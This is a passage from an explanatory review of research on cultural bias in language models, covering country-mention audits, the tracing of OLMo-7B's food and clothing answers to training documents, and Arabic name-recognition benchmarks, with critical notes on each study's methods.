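Other scores also look odd. Spain scored zero for festivals with Gemini, even though La Tomatina, a mass tomato fight, is an obvious answer to "What are the most unique festivals?" Japan scored zero for clothing, although the kimono is the repository's own example of a Japanese garment. Some scores seem too high. Gemini apparently mentioned Colombian athletes in 96% of its answers about sportspeople, as often as American athletes, but mentioned Brazilian athletes in only 20%.

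Errors in matching are the most likely cause. The paper does not describe how the researchers matched names in the answers to those in the repository. A strict match would miss alternative spellings, while a loose one could confuse two athletes with the same name. Until someone checks the models' full answers, individual cells are weak evidence, and some averages depend on them. Colombia's average with Gemini, for example, is 0.19 but would be 0.07 without the score for sportspeople.

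GPT-4o's results contain a plainer mistake, with identical scores for clothing and historical events in all 29 countries. The match appears in both the October 2025 preprint by Stepanyan and colleagues and the version published in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. Two such different subjects would not produce the same 29 numbers by chance, so one column is almost certainly a copy of the other.

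The events column is probably the wrong one. Across the 29 countries, GPT-4o's shared numbers correlate more closely with Gemini's clothing scores (0.69) than with its events scores (0.46). Ghana and Nigeria, for instance, both score 0.16 in GPT-4o's shared column and in Gemini's clothing column, but zero in Gemini's events column.

If the events column is wrong, GPT-4o's true average for the United States could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.64, depending on the missing score. The mistake would matter more for Nigeria, whose average of 0.05 comes entirely from the two identical columns because its other five GPT-4o scores are zero.

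### Sample size and the Gemini-written list

Twenty-five answers are too few to reliably distinguish between similar scores. Even if the answers were independent, a score of 0.44 would have a margin of error of about ±0.19, and a score of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. The real uncertainty is larger because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Of Gemini's 114 non-zero scores, 32 are exactly 0.20, as would be expected if a country often appears in every answer to one of the five prompts and in no answers to the others. The choice of prompts may therefore matter more than the number of answers.

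The repository might also favour Gemini, because an earlier Gemini model generated part of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro may name the same artifacts as Gemini 1.5 Pro, while an artifact that only GPT-4o named might not be on the list. But the averages show no obvious advantage for Gemini. GPT-4o scored higher for 23 of the 29 countries, Gemini for four, and they tied on two.

Uneven coverage in the repository does not fully explain the low scores either. Ghana and Indonesia had community contributions, which should have made their artifacts easier to recognise, yet they scored far below Argentina, which had none.

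Argentina's scores are also hard to explain by web popularity alone. It averaged 0.37 with Gemini and 0.38 with GPT-4o, well above France and Japan. South Korea, a wealthy country with internationally popular food and music, averaged only 0.07 and 0.08. Stepanyan and colleagues did not compare their scores with the amount of web content about each country, so the audit does not test whether popularity causes the differences. Matching errors may explain some of these results, and the models may mention some countries more often for reasons other than popularity.

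The audit supports the rough conclusion that both models mentioned the United States far more often than most countries and rarely mentioned Nigeria, Indonesia or Armenia. It does not support a precise ranking of the countries in between.

### Similar results from image models

Kannen and colleagues found a similar tendency in image generators. They gave four models prompts such as "High definition photo of a monument", using five wordings and 80 random starting points to produce 400 images per concept. Software then estimated which country each image was most closely associated with, and the images leaned towards popular, well-represented countries. Human reviewers checked a small sample and judged the software's identifications about 70% accurate, so these results are approximate too.

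The researchers measured how evenly a set of images was spread across countries, rather than scoring one country at a time. They used the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different things in a collection. When images are compared only by country, its standard form is exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is the share of images from country *i*. Eight images score 8 if each comes from a different country, 2 if four come from Italy and four from India, and 1 if all come from the same country. Dividing the score by the number of images gives a figure between 0 and 1, so sets of different sizes can be compared.

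Google's Imagen 2 scored 0.59 for pictures of dishes, equivalent to about 4.7 countries in every eight images, and 0.50 for landmarks, or four countries. Playground scored 0.51 for dishes and 0.34 for landmarks. Stable Diffusion XL had a wider spread of countries for landmarks than for dishes, and the fourth model scored almost the same on both. So the models did not consistently draw landmarks from a wider range of countries than dishes, even though Wikidata appears to cover landmarks better than food.

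### Default mentions and knowledge

Stepanyan and colleagues say they measured what models mention by default, not the most they could produce if asked. GPT-4o's score of zero for Ghanaian cuisine therefore does not mean that it had never learned about banku. The audit did not include direct questions about the same artifacts, so it cannot distinguish artifacts a model never learned about from those it knows but does not mention by default.

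Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on SCALE, make a similar distinction in *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*. They separate a model's ability to retrieve accurate knowledge about many artifacts from its ability to represent the breadth and variety of a culture. A model could answer every factual question about Ghanaian food correctly and still suggest pasta whenever someone asked what to cook.

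They also include a skill they call cultural scoping: working out from the available clues whether a person wants a global or a local answer, and which culture is relevant. The SCALE prompts gave few such clues, since all were in English and none included the user's location. A good answer for someone in Accra would probably differ from one for someone in Chicago, but the models had no way to tell the two users apart.

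This makes it hard to say what a fair score would be. Stepanyan and colleagues describe most countries as underrepresented but set no target. Equal scores for all 29 countries would give Armenia, with about three million people, the same prominence as India. Scores in proportion to population would leave Armenia out of almost every answer. The gap between countries' scores is therefore more informative than any one country's low score.

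Google and OpenAI have since replaced both models with newer generations. The audit's results describe how the two models behaved in 2025, and only a repeat of the audit could show whether current models have the same defaults.

### Earlier evidence from holidays

An earlier study, *CPOPQA* (Jiang and Joshi, 2023), tested whether models had learned how popular different artifacts are. It collected 459 holidays from 58 countries and estimated each one's popularity in the United States and Britain from how often its name appeared in American and British books from 1800 to 2019. It then gave models two, three or five holidays from one country and asked for a ranking by popularity.

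The best model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, ranked five holidays by popularity in the United States in exactly the right order only 6.6% of the time, compared with 0.8% for random guessing. It picked the most popular of the five 62% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. With only two holidays to compare, it was right 54.8% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. Choosing the holiday with the longer Wikipedia article was right 59.2% of the time.

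GPT-3.5 had therefore learned something about how popular holidays are, though not very precisely. The reference ranking was also rough, agreeing with human judgements only about 60% of the time. It measured how often American and British authors wrote about a holiday, which may have little to do with how many people celebrate it in its home country. Among holidays that belonged to a single country, Jiang and Joshi found that the models ranked those from populous countries more accurately than those from small ones.

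## OLMo-7B: tracing food and clothing answers back to training documents

The SCALE audit could not show why GPT-4o never mentioned a Ghanaian dish, because OpenAI keeps its training data private. To trace a model's answers to the text it learned from, researchers need a published training corpus and software that can search it. Both exist for OLMo-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Its corpus, Dolma, contains about three trillion tokens. Other researchers had already indexed Dolma, so anyone can look up the documents that contain a word such as "kimono".

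In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) examined which foods and clothes OLMo-7B associates with each of 110 cultures, and whether its training documents support those associations. They considered Pythia, another model family with searchable training data, but judged it too weak for the task.

### The prompts

The researchers took their prompts and list of cultures from *CULTURE-GEN* (2024), a study some of them had worked on. The food prompt began "My neighbor is Ghanaian" (or another nationality) and continued "At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". The clothing prompt ended with "is probably wearing". Each prompt also had "he" and "she" versions.

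OLMo-7B had not gone through post-training, so it continued the sentence. The team sampled 100 continuations of each version, which makes 300 per culture and topic and 66,000 in total. They then used Llama 3 70B, a larger model from Meta, to extract the foods and garments, which yielded 2,370 different food items and 1,002 clothing items.

The "cultures" are countries and territories. Thirteen are African, including Ghana but not Togo, so the study could credit akple to Ghana but not to the Ewe in Togo. Finland appears twice on the published list, as a Western European country and as a Nordic one.

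### Which documents count

The team's method, MEMOed (short for "memorization from pretraining document"), starts with an item the model produced for a culture, such as miso soup for Japan. It retrieves the training documents that mention the item and calculates three numbers for each.

The token distance is the number of tokens between the culture and the item where they appear closest together. OLMo-7B processed text in stretches of up to 2,048 tokens during training, so it could not connect two words that were further apart. The sentence distance is the number of sentences between them. The document signal-to-noise ratio compares mentions of the culture with mentions of all other cultures:

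*d*<sub>SNR</sub> = log₂ [ *n*<sub>culture</sub> / (*n*<sub>others</sub> + ε) ]

Here *n*<sub>culture</sub> is the number of times the document mentions the culture, by country or nationality, and *n*<sub>others</sub> is the number of times it mentions any other culture. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The ratio is about 0 if the culture has as many mentions as all the others combined, 1 if it has twice as many, and −1 if it has half as many.

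A document counts as evidence under either of two rules:

- **Global relevance:** the ratio is at least 0, and the culture and the item are no more than 2,048 tokens apart.
- **Local relevance:** the ratio is between −1 and 0, and the culture and the item are no more than two sentences apart.

Suppose a page mentions Japan six times and other cultures twice. Its ratio is log₂(6/2), or about 1.58, so it counts if "miso soup" appears within 2,048 tokens of "Japan". A page with three mentions of Japan and five of other cultures has a ratio of log₂(3/5), or about −0.74, and counts only if the two terms are within two sentences of each other. If a page mentions Japan twice and other cultures five times, its ratio is about −1.32 and it does not count, even if one sentence says that Japanese people eat miso soup for breakfast.

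Li and colleagues added the local rule because they found that documents in the middle range often contained highly relevant passages. A document can count even if it isn't about food. For example, a page about Chinese New Year counted towards wonton noodle soup because it listed the dishes people prepare for the festival.

Both rules require the document to name the country or nationality. A cook in Accra who posts a banku recipe for her neighbours has no reason to write "Ghana", so MEMOed would not count her page. MEMOed also relies on string-based search, which Gottesman and colleagues criticise for missing the same information when it is worded differently. These omissions probably affect local writing more than travel guides and restaurant reviews, which usually say where a dish comes from.

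### Which items count as memorized

MEMOed next calculates a contribution score for the item and each culture, which is the number of documents that count for the culture divided by the number that mention the item. If 1,000 documents mention a soup and 300 of them count for Japan, Japan's score is 0.3.

The researchers compare the contribution scores of all the cultures for which OLMo-7B produced the item. They convert each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it is above the average, and classify the item as memorized for any culture with a z-score of at least 2.6. Z-scores are unreliable in small groups, so when the model produced an item for five cultures or fewer, they classify it as memorized only for the culture with the highest contribution score, provided that score is above 1/110 (about 0.9%).

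A dish that the model produced for six or seven cultures can never count as memorized, even if every document about it concerns the same country. This is because no z-score among *n* values can exceed √(*n* − 1), which is 2.24 for six values and 2.45 for seven.

"Memorized" therefore describes a pattern in the training documents, not whether the model could explain the dish. The method also covers only dishes that appeared in the 300 continuations, so a culture with no memorized items could have either a learning gap or a default gap.

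### Four kinds of association

Li and colleagues sort the pairings of items and cultures into four kinds:

- **Memorized association:** the documents tie the item distinctly to the culture, as with miso soup and Japan.
- **Diffuse association:** the model produces the item for at least 55 of the 110 cultures, and the documents do not tie it to any of them. Examples are chicken, rice, jeans and T-shirts.
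- **Cross-culture generalization:** the model produces an item for one culture that it memorized for another, such as a kimono for South Korea.
- **Weak association generalization:** the item is a vaguer version of a memorized one, or a variation on a diffuse one. "Robe" can stand in for "kimono", "grilled chicken" for the Indonesian dish *ayam goreng*, and "black t-shirt" for "t-shirt".

To find the vaguer versions, the researchers asked a post-trained OLMo-7B to define each memorized item, then looked for unclassified items that resembled the definitions. In the rest of this section, "generic" refers to diffuse items and "borrowed" refers to cross-culture items.

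### What OLMo-7B produced

The results look very different depending on whether one counts each item once or counts how often the model used it.

| | Memorized | Generic | Borrowed | Vaguer versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different food items | 1,098 (46%) | 98 (4%) | already counted as memorized | 893 (38%) |
| Share of food responses | 4.1% | 79.2% | about 11% | about 5% |
| Different clothing items | 258 (26%) | 110 (11%) | already counted as memorized | 649 (65%) |
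| Share of clothing responses | 0.8% | 91.1% | about 4% | about 3% |

Nearly half of the different foods are memorized for some culture, but most of them rarely come up, while the model repeats 98 generic foods constantly. The percentages imply that, of 300 food responses for an average culture, roughly 238 are generic, 33 are borrowed and only 12 name the culture's own memorized dishes. The clothing items in the table add up to 1,017, slightly more than the 1,002 that Li and colleagues extracted, so either some items are in two categories or the counts contain a small error.

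The model had memorized at least one food for 97 of the 110 cultures, but clothing for only 45. It averaged about 11 foods per culture and about two items of clothing.

Cultures that appear in more training documents tend to have more memorized items, with a rank correlation of 0.670 for food and 0.540 for clothing. But there are clear exceptions. Morocco and Nigeria are among the top five cultures for memorized food, along with Mexico, India and Japan, while South Africa is in the bottom five. Memorized dishes made up 42% of the responses for Mexico and almost 30% for India, but only 11.5% for China and none for Trinidad and Tobago.

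Nigeria ranks in the top five here, although Gemini and GPT-4o almost never mentioned its food in the SCALE audit. The two studies used different models and methods, but the contrast is consistent with a default gap because SCALE's prompts named no country, while the OLMo-7B prompt said that the neighbour was Nigerian.

Part of the correlation with document counts comes from the method itself. A country that people write about often appears in more documents about almost any dish, which raises its contribution scores. The measure of how well documented a culture is and the count of items the model had memorized for it therefore rely on closely related information.

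### Do people agree with the labels?

As a more independent check, 257 people living in the United States but born in one of eight countries, including Ghana, judged whether items originated in their culture or were emblematic of it. Three people judged each item. Their answers matched MEMOed's labels with a weighted F1 score of 0.845 for clothing and 0.670 for food, where 1 means perfect agreement.

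The clothing score may be less impressive than it seems, because weighted F1 depends mostly on the larger category. If nine out of ten garments were not emblematic, someone who answered "no" every time would score about 0.85. Some of the disagreements make sense. MEMOed classified the business suit as memorized for Japan and the Western-style bridal gown for India, and although neither is emblematic, people there wear them.

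The results for Vietnam are hard to reconcile. Li and colleagues give the *ao dai*, a long Vietnamese tunic, as an example of a memorized garment, but Vietnam is also in the bottom five for memorized clothing. Since 65 cultures had no memorized clothing, a country in the bottom five should have none.

### Generic items crowding out specific ones

Li and colleagues argue that generic items displace specific ones in OLMo-7B's answers because the generic ones are so common in its training corpus. The model chooses each next token at random from the most likely candidates, and "shirt" is a likely continuation for almost any nationality.

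To measure this, the researchers divided each generic item's count in the corpus by the count of each memorized item, then averaged the results. This "overshadowing ratio" was above 1,000 for almost all the generic clothes, but a few very rare garments can inflate such an average. Suppose "T-shirt" appears a million times, one memorized garment 100,000 times and another 100 times. The ratios are 10 and 10,000, and their average is 5,005, although "T-shirt" is only ten times as common as the first garment.

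The model named generic items with higher ratios for more cultures (rank correlations of 0.551 for clothing and 0.519 for food). But every generic item's ratio uses the same set of memorized items, so ranking by ratio gives the same order as ranking by frequency. The result shows that the model produces common generic words for more cultures. To show that these words displace specific ones, researchers would have to make "shirt" rarer in the training data and see whether the model named more local garments.

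Generic responses may also be correct. A Japanese neighbour probably is wearing a shirt, and the prompt requires only a probable answer. For example, nearly 96% of the clothing responses for the United States are generic and about 3% are memorized, even though it is one of the most frequently mentioned countries in the corpus. Jeans became popular in America before they spread around the world, but MEMOed treats them as generic because OLMo-7B names them for people of every nationality.

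A newer version of OLMo-7B named more different foods for Morocco (107) than for France (42), and more clothing items for Azerbaijan (97) than for the United States (28). Variety alone is a poor sign of cultural knowledge, because a long list can consist of generic, vague or borrowed items.

### Items from other cultures

Borrowed dishes appeared almost three times as often as a culture's own memorized ones, and borrowed clothes about five times as often. The borrowed items came mostly from well-documented cultures. The more documents about food or clothing mentioned a culture, the more often its memorized items appeared in responses for other cultures (rank correlations of 0.716 for food and 0.763 for clothing). These correlations partly follow from the earlier ones, because a culture with more memorized items also has more items that could appear in those responses.

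The model's answers tended to include more food borrowed from other cultures when the culture in question was less documented, with a correlation of −0.521. For clothing there was almost no relationship (−0.099). Egypt, one of the exceptions, ranks 27th out of 110 for mentions in the corpus, yet 2.9% of its clothing responses contained items memorized for Iran.

Li and colleagues suspected that the model transfers an item from one culture to another when both cultures appear together in documents on a shared topic. For four items (the hijab, the kimono, biryani and *churrasco*, a style of grilled meat), they used software to extract keywords from documents that mention the item and both cultures. In documents that mention the kimono, Japan and South Korea, the keywords included "fashion", "traditional" and "wedding", which makes a transfer plausible. When the second country was El Salvador,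 they included "martial", "dell" and "laptop". These examples illustrate the idea but don't test it, because the researchers did not check whether similar documents exist for pairs of cultures where no transfer took place.

### When a dish belongs to more than one country

Some items counted as borrowed from another culture also belong to the culture the model was asked about. Biryani, a spiced rice dish, is a staple of celebrations in both Pakistan and India. MEMOed classifies it as memorized for India, so a response from OLMo-7B that a Pakistani neighbour probably likes biryani counts as naming another culture's food. The same happens with responses about Bangladesh.

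The z-score threshold makes this likely for any shared dish. Suppose the documents tie a dish equally to two countries and to no others. Both z-scores are then √[(*n* − 2)/2], where *n* is the number of cultures for which the model produced the dish. They reach the 2.6 threshold only if *n* is at least 16. If the documents tie the dish more strongly to one country, that country can pass the threshold while the other falls short.

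The signal-to-noise ratio can have the same effect within a single document. A page on South Asian cooking that names India five times and Pakistan twice has a ratio of about 1.32 for India and −1.32 for Pakistan, so it counts for India but not for Pakistan, even if its biryani recipe comes from Karachi. The method therefore reproduces the bias it was designed to study, because it favors the country that people write about most.

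The hijab is an even clearer case because women wear it in dozens of countries, but MEMOed attributes it to Iran and counts it as borrowed when the model produces it for Saudi Arabia, Iraq, Pakistan, Indonesia or Egypt. Keywords from the associated training documents include "government", "rights" and "politics", so news about Iran's dress laws is a likely reason for the attribution. Items memorized for Iran appear in 6.2% of Saudi clothing responses, and many of those may be hijabs.

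The average shares of borrowed items, 11% for food and 4% for clothing, therefore overstate how often the model is wrong. Li and colleagues did not separate shared items, such as biryani for a Pakistani neighbour, from wrong ones, such as a kimono for a Kenyan neighbour, so the size of the overstatement is unknown.

### One small model

The main results changed little when the researchers varied their settings. With a z-score threshold of 2 instead of 2.6, the correlations between memorized items and document counts were nearly the same, at 0.688 for food and 0.569 for clothing. Sampling from more or fewer candidate tokens produced mostly the same items.

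The researchers repeated the analysis on OLMo-7B-0424, a newer version trained on a different edition of Dolma, and found correlations of 0.829 for food and 0.591 for clothing. These results are weaker evidence than they appear because each correlation was based on only ten cultures, picked from those with the most and the fewest different items. Choosing extremes can exaggerate a correlation. With ten cultures, 0.591 also falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

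OLMo-7B is also far smaller than the models behind today's chatbots, and it had no post-training. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that larger models store many more rare facts, so OLMo-7B's lack of memorized clothing for 65 cultures is weak evidence of what a frontier model knows. The tendency to fall back on generic items might carry over better to larger models, since it concerns what a model mentions rather than what it knows, but the study cannot show this.

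Researchers could now repeat the test on better models. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announced fully open models with up to 32 billion parameters in November 2025, and a year later Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five small ones, saved at several points during training. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced answers from a larger model, a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, using OLMoTrace, which matches phrases in a model's answer to its training text. For one set of moral questions in Arabic, Hindi and Spanish, 72–78% of the matches came from a single large web collection, but the share was lower in Chinese and especially in Russian.

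### Correlation and cause

MEMOed finds documents that could have taught the model an association, but it does not test whether they did. Testing this would require changing the documents and retraining the model. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) did this for simple facts, such as the capital of France, using OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

They started from a saved copy of each model from early in training and found facts that it was about to learn. In the next batch of training data, they replaced every document that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", with an unrelated document. Then they resumed training. Because they swapped documents instead of deleting them, the model still trained on the same amount of text, which avoids a weakness in Kandpal and colleagues' deletion experiment.

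Accuracy on the chosen facts fell, while accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so documents that mention two things together do help a model learn the connection. But accuracy on the chosen facts stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for that type of question. The models failed to learn the facts at all only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either half of a fact. This meant replacing 17–44% of the batch, compared with 0.5–5% in the first experiment.

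Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned the rest from earlier batches or by linking facts across several documents. If models learn about dishes in the same way, MEMOed misses part of the evidence, because it uses only documents that name both the dish and the country. A model could learn from one page that banku goes with okra stew and from another that okra stew is popular in Accra. An item that fails MEMOed's test may therefore still come from the training data.

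### Looking inside the models

MEMOed compares a model's training data with its outputs. *CulTrace* (Yu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) studies the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes while processing text. An earlier version, *Entangled in Representations*, examined three models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters and reported Western dominance and "cultural flattening", in which these representations blur less documented cultures into dominant ones.

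Some of the evidence came from attention scores, which measure how strongly a model draws on one part of a text while processing another. For questions about cultures with less-resourced languages, the researchers compared the attention given to wrong answers from different cultures. Five of the six comparisons between less-resourced and better-resourced cultures were statistically significant. The evidence for Western dominance is much weaker. Only two of the 18 comparisons between Asian regions and Europe or America were significant, and chance would produce about one.

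The models answered fewer questions correctly about cultures with less-resourced languages, but their mistakes did not lean more towards dominant cultures. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited knowledge of those cultures. By contrast, OLMo-7B named more food from other cultures when the culture in question was less documented. The two studies measure different things, though, since one used multiple-choice questions and the other let the model name anything.

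The revised paper uses additional models, trained to translate the internal representations into English one layer at a time. A model processes text through a series of layers, each working on the output of the previous one. When Llama 3.1 8B answered a question about snacks in South Korean shopping malls, the translations referred to Japanese snacks in layers 10 to 14. They first mentioned Korea in layer 18 and *hotteok*, a filled pancake that the model gave as its answer, in layer 22.

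This resembles OLMo-7B assigning the kimono to South Korea, except that Llama corrected the error before answering. Across one set of questions, the right country first appeared in the translations at layer 13 on average for China and the United States, but at layer 22 for Algeria. Before that, Llama's most common wrong guess for every country was Japan. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, it was the United States. Llama's default to Japan is hard to describe as Western dominance, though the translations come from trained models that can make mistakes.

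In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) found that models may recognise a name but fail to produce it. They tested 18 open models on 27 mythological roles, such as the sun god, in each of ten cultures. On average, the models were right 26% of the time when asked for a name outright and 67% of the time when choosing from ten names, one from each culture. Olmo 3.1 32B, a later relative of OLMo-7B, scored 32% and 76%.

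Chelombitko and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could identify the culture from the models' internal representations 79% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from spelling, because a classifier given only the spelling of the names was right 60% of the time. The multiple-choice results are more relevant to food and clothing, since they suggest that counting only what a model produces without being shown options can greatly underestimate what it recognises. On questions about Roman mythology, 49% of the wrong choices were the Greek figure with the same role, which resembles a model mentioning a kimono in an answer about South Korea.

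## Arabic names and dishes: when language matters more than frequency

Li and colleagues prompted OLMo-7B in English. Research on Arabic has found that models often handle Arab names worse in Arabic than in English, even though people who write in a local language mention local things more often. This is partly because of how Arabic words work, and not because the names are rare.

### The first CAMeL benchmark

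*Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) introduced CAMeL, which tests whether models writing in Arabic choose names that suit an Arab setting. The title refers to models that suggested alcoholic drinks even when the Arabic prompt mentioned Islamic prayer.

CAMeL consists of 628 short texts from Twitter/X, each with a name replaced by a blank, and a list of 20,368 Arab and Western names for people, places, dishes, drinks, garments and other things. In 250 of the texts, a reference to Arab culture means that only an Arab name fits. The other 378 are neutral.

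While compiling the list, the researchers found a gap in Wikidata. Its drinks with Arabic labels included 49 Western ones and two Arab ones, and its dishes included 179 Western and 87 Arab ones. They then searched an Arabic web crawl for words that followed phrases such as "recipe of", which added 239 Arab dishes and 52 Arab drinks. Most of the Arab dishes in CAMeL were therefore on the Arabic web but not in the Wikidata lists.

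### The cultural bias score

To measure the models' preferences, Naous and colleagues compared how likely a model considered each Arab and each Western name as a filling for the same blank. For a text *t*, *N* Arab names *aᵢ* and *M* Western names *bⱼ*, the cultural bias score is

CBS = (1 / *NM*) Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* **1**[*P*(*bⱼ* | *t*) > *P*(*aᵢ* | *t*)]

The term **1**[…] equals 1 if the model gives the Western name the higher probability and 0 otherwise, so the score is the percentage of Arab–Western pairs in which the Western name is more probable.

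In an invented example, a model gives these probabilities to dishes in a text about cooking an Arab lunch: makloube 0.4%, mansaf 0.1%, pizza 0.6%, lasagna 0.3% and ravioli 0.05%. Pairing each of the two Arab dishes, makloube and mansaf, with each of the three Western ones gives six pairs. Only pizza is more probable than makloube, while pizza and lasagna are both more probable than mansaf. The Western dish is more probable in three of the six pairs, so the score is 50%.

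In texts that call for an Arab name, an ideal model would score close to zero, and a model whose probabilities had nothing to do with culture would score about 50%. The models' averages ranged from about 46% to 63%. Naous and colleagues describe this as a preference for Western names, but for many of the models, the results are better evidence that the setting did not affect their probabilities.

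GPT-3.5 leaned towards Western names, with scores of 64% for food, 66% for drinks, 63% for men's clothing and 68% for women's clothing. It averaged 62% on the Arab texts and 61% on the neutral ones, so the reference to Arab culture made almost no difference. JAIS, a model trained on Arabic and English, averaged 51% on the Arab texts.

The score also gives every name on the list equal weight, so a model that ranked makloube first could still score badly if it ranked pizza above dozens of obscure Arab dishes. It measures preferences across the whole list, not how often a model would write the wrong dish.

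The choice of garments on the lists may explain part of the clothing score. The Arab list has traditional garments, such as the *jellabiya*, a long robe, while the Western list includes the hoodie. Many people in Arab countries wear both, so they probably mention hoodies online more often than they would if they wore only traditional clothing.

### Western content in Arabic text

Even some models trained only on Arabic scored around 50%. To find out why, the researchers built a simple word-prediction model from each of six Arabic text collections and calculated each model's cultural bias score. These models predict words from counts of four-word sequences, so their scores reflect what the text contains.

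Arabic Wikipedia scored as the most Western, followed by international news and a general web crawl. Local news and Twitter/X posts scored as the least Western. Naous and colleagues attribute the Wikipedia result to its many articles about Western subjects, and suggest that machine translation from English may have had a similar effect on the crawl.

This fits the frequency account, in which models learn best what their training text mentions most. But frequency does not obviously explain another result in CAMeL. Most models were better at picking out Western place names than Arab ones in Arabic sentences, sometimes by 20 points on a 100-point scale, even though the names were already in the sentences and the models did not have to recall them.

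### CAMeL-2: the same test in Arabic and English

In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) investigated this result with a larger benchmark, CAMeL-2, which has 58,086 names and 367 texts, all in both Arabic and English. The texts are the 250 Arab ones from CAMeL and 117 new, longer ones that refer to the missing name less directly.

The names include 35,200 places but only 2,283 dishes and 255 drinks. CAMeL-2 has no festivals and omits the 119 garments in the original. The results are therefore strongest for place names and weakest for the kinds of artifact that Wikidata covers poorly.

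In the main test, Naous and Xu put each name into about 15 texts and asked a model to extract it, for example by asking which food dish the text mentions. They tested up to 1,000 Arab and 1,000 Western names of each type. The table shows how often Llama 3.3 70B answered correctly.

| Type of name | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
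| Places | 80.66% | 95.59% | 98.58% | 99.89% |
| Women's first names | 63.38% | 77.39% | 99.86% | 99.14% |
| Sports clubs | 68.58% | 79.01% | 92.77% | 96.02% |
| Dishes | 84.08% | 84.71% | 95.84% | 98.21% |
| Drinks | 82.65% | 78.19% | 99.14% | 97.71% |

Weak Arabic alone cannot explain the result for places. Switching from English to Arabic lowered Llama's score by about 4 points on Western places but 18 on Arab ones, although the surrounding texts were the same.

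In Arabic, however, Llama did almost equally well with Arab and Western dishes, and it did better with Arab drinks than with Western ones. AceGPT-v2 70B, a version of Llama 3 with extra Arabic training, extracted Arab dishes 9 points more accurately than Western ones. XLM-R, an older and much smaller model, did almost 10 points worse with Arab dishes than with Western ones. Naous and Xu's general conclusion that models recognise Western names better in Arabic is well supported for places, but not for food.

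When the models filled in blanks, by contrast, cultural bias scores were lower in English than in Arabic for nearly all types of name, falling to 15–30% for people and places. Food and drink were the exception, and the models struggled with them in both languages. The frequency gap described in earlier sections is a more likely explanation than ambiguous Arabic words, which can't explain a failure that persists in English. English web text mentions lasagna far more often than makloube, but Naous and Xu did not test this explanation separately for food.

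### Accuracy falls for the most common names

Naous and Xu next compared accuracy with how often each Arab name appears online. The developers of the main models had not published their training data, so the researchers counted names in mC4, a public web crawl sorted by language. They grouped the names by count, from fewer than ten appearances to more than a million.

Rare names did badly, as the frequency account predicts. For dishes and people's names in Arabic, accuracy rose gradually as the names became more common. The models did best with names that appeared roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times. But above a million appearances, accuracy fell again, much more steeply in Arabic than in English. The most common Arab names also had the highest cultural bias scores in the fill-in-the-blank test.

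The most common names were not the easiest for the models. The researchers counted strings of letters, not references to a particular dish or place. The Arabic word for makloube, a dish of rice, meat and vegetables that cooks turn upside down to serve, also means "flipped", so its count includes mentions of flipped cars and tables in the crawl.

Kandpal and colleagues had avoided much of this problem by using entity linking. A high count in CAMeL-2 may mean only that the word is common, while the dish or village with the same name is rarely mentioned. The drop above a million therefore does not show that a model gets worse as it is trained on more text about a dish.

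### Words with more than one meaning

Naous and Xu tested the effect of double meanings on place names. For each Arab country, they took the 100 places that appeared most often in mC4, then used an Arabic dictionary to find the names that are also ordinary words. One village name, for example, is also the Arabic word for "proposed".

Models with about 70 billion parameters extracted nearly 90% of the names with no other meaning, but only about 70% of those that were also ordinary words. Smaller models did worse on both kinds of names, but the gap between the two kinds was similar. In countries where many place names are ordinary words, Llama's accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. It was highest for the Comoros, where most names come from the Comorian language and have no other meaning in Arabic. Western names also rarely have a second meaning in Arabic, and Llama's accuracy on them was close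 to 90% for every country.

In English, a capital letter distinguishes the name Mark from the verb "mark", but Arabic has no capitals. To measure how ambiguous names are in each language, the researchers recorded how often common names appeared in web text as nouns, adjectives, verbs or other parts of speech, and calculated the entropy of the results. A word that is always a noun has an entropy of zero, and a word split evenly between two roles has an entropy of 1 bit. People's names had an entropy of 0.80 bits in Arabic and 0.10 in English. Removing the capitals raised the English figure to 0.27, so capitals explain only part of the difference.

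The English versions of the same tests support this explanation, because most Arab place names lose their second meaning in English and Llama's accuracy recovers. There are a few exceptions, such as the Arabic women's name Asia, which is spelled like the continent in English. Models had trouble with very common names like this in English too.

Western names may also be easier to spot in Arabic. A transliterated name such as "lasagna" does not look like an ordinary Arabic word, so a model could guess that it is the name without knowing what it refers to. This may be why Llama found 96% of the Western places in Arabic texts, even though the sample must have included many small towns.

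### Overlap with Farsi and Urdu

Farsi, Urdu and several other languages also use the Arabic script, so an Arab name may be an ordinary word in one of them. Naous and Xu give the example of a Moroccan town whose name is written like the Farsi word for "weight". If a model is trained on both languages, its training data contains the same letters used in two unrelated ways.

The researchers counted how often each Arab name appeared in the Farsi, Urdu, Pashto, Kurdish and Tajik parts of mC4. The higher the count, the less accurately the models extracted the name, especially for places and dishes. People's names were less affected, perhaps because speakers of these languages use many of the same first names.

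This evidence is weaker than the evidence on double meanings. Farsi and Urdu have borrowed heavily from Arabic, so a word common in them is often common in Arabic too. The count may therefore partly measure the ambiguity of the Arabic word. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare names that are equally ambiguous in Arabic but differ in how common they are in Farsi or Urdu.

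### How models split Arabic words

Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, usually keep frequent words whole. If "flipped" is common enough to have its own token, the model receives the same token whether the text is about a car or a meal, and must infer the meaning from the surrounding words.

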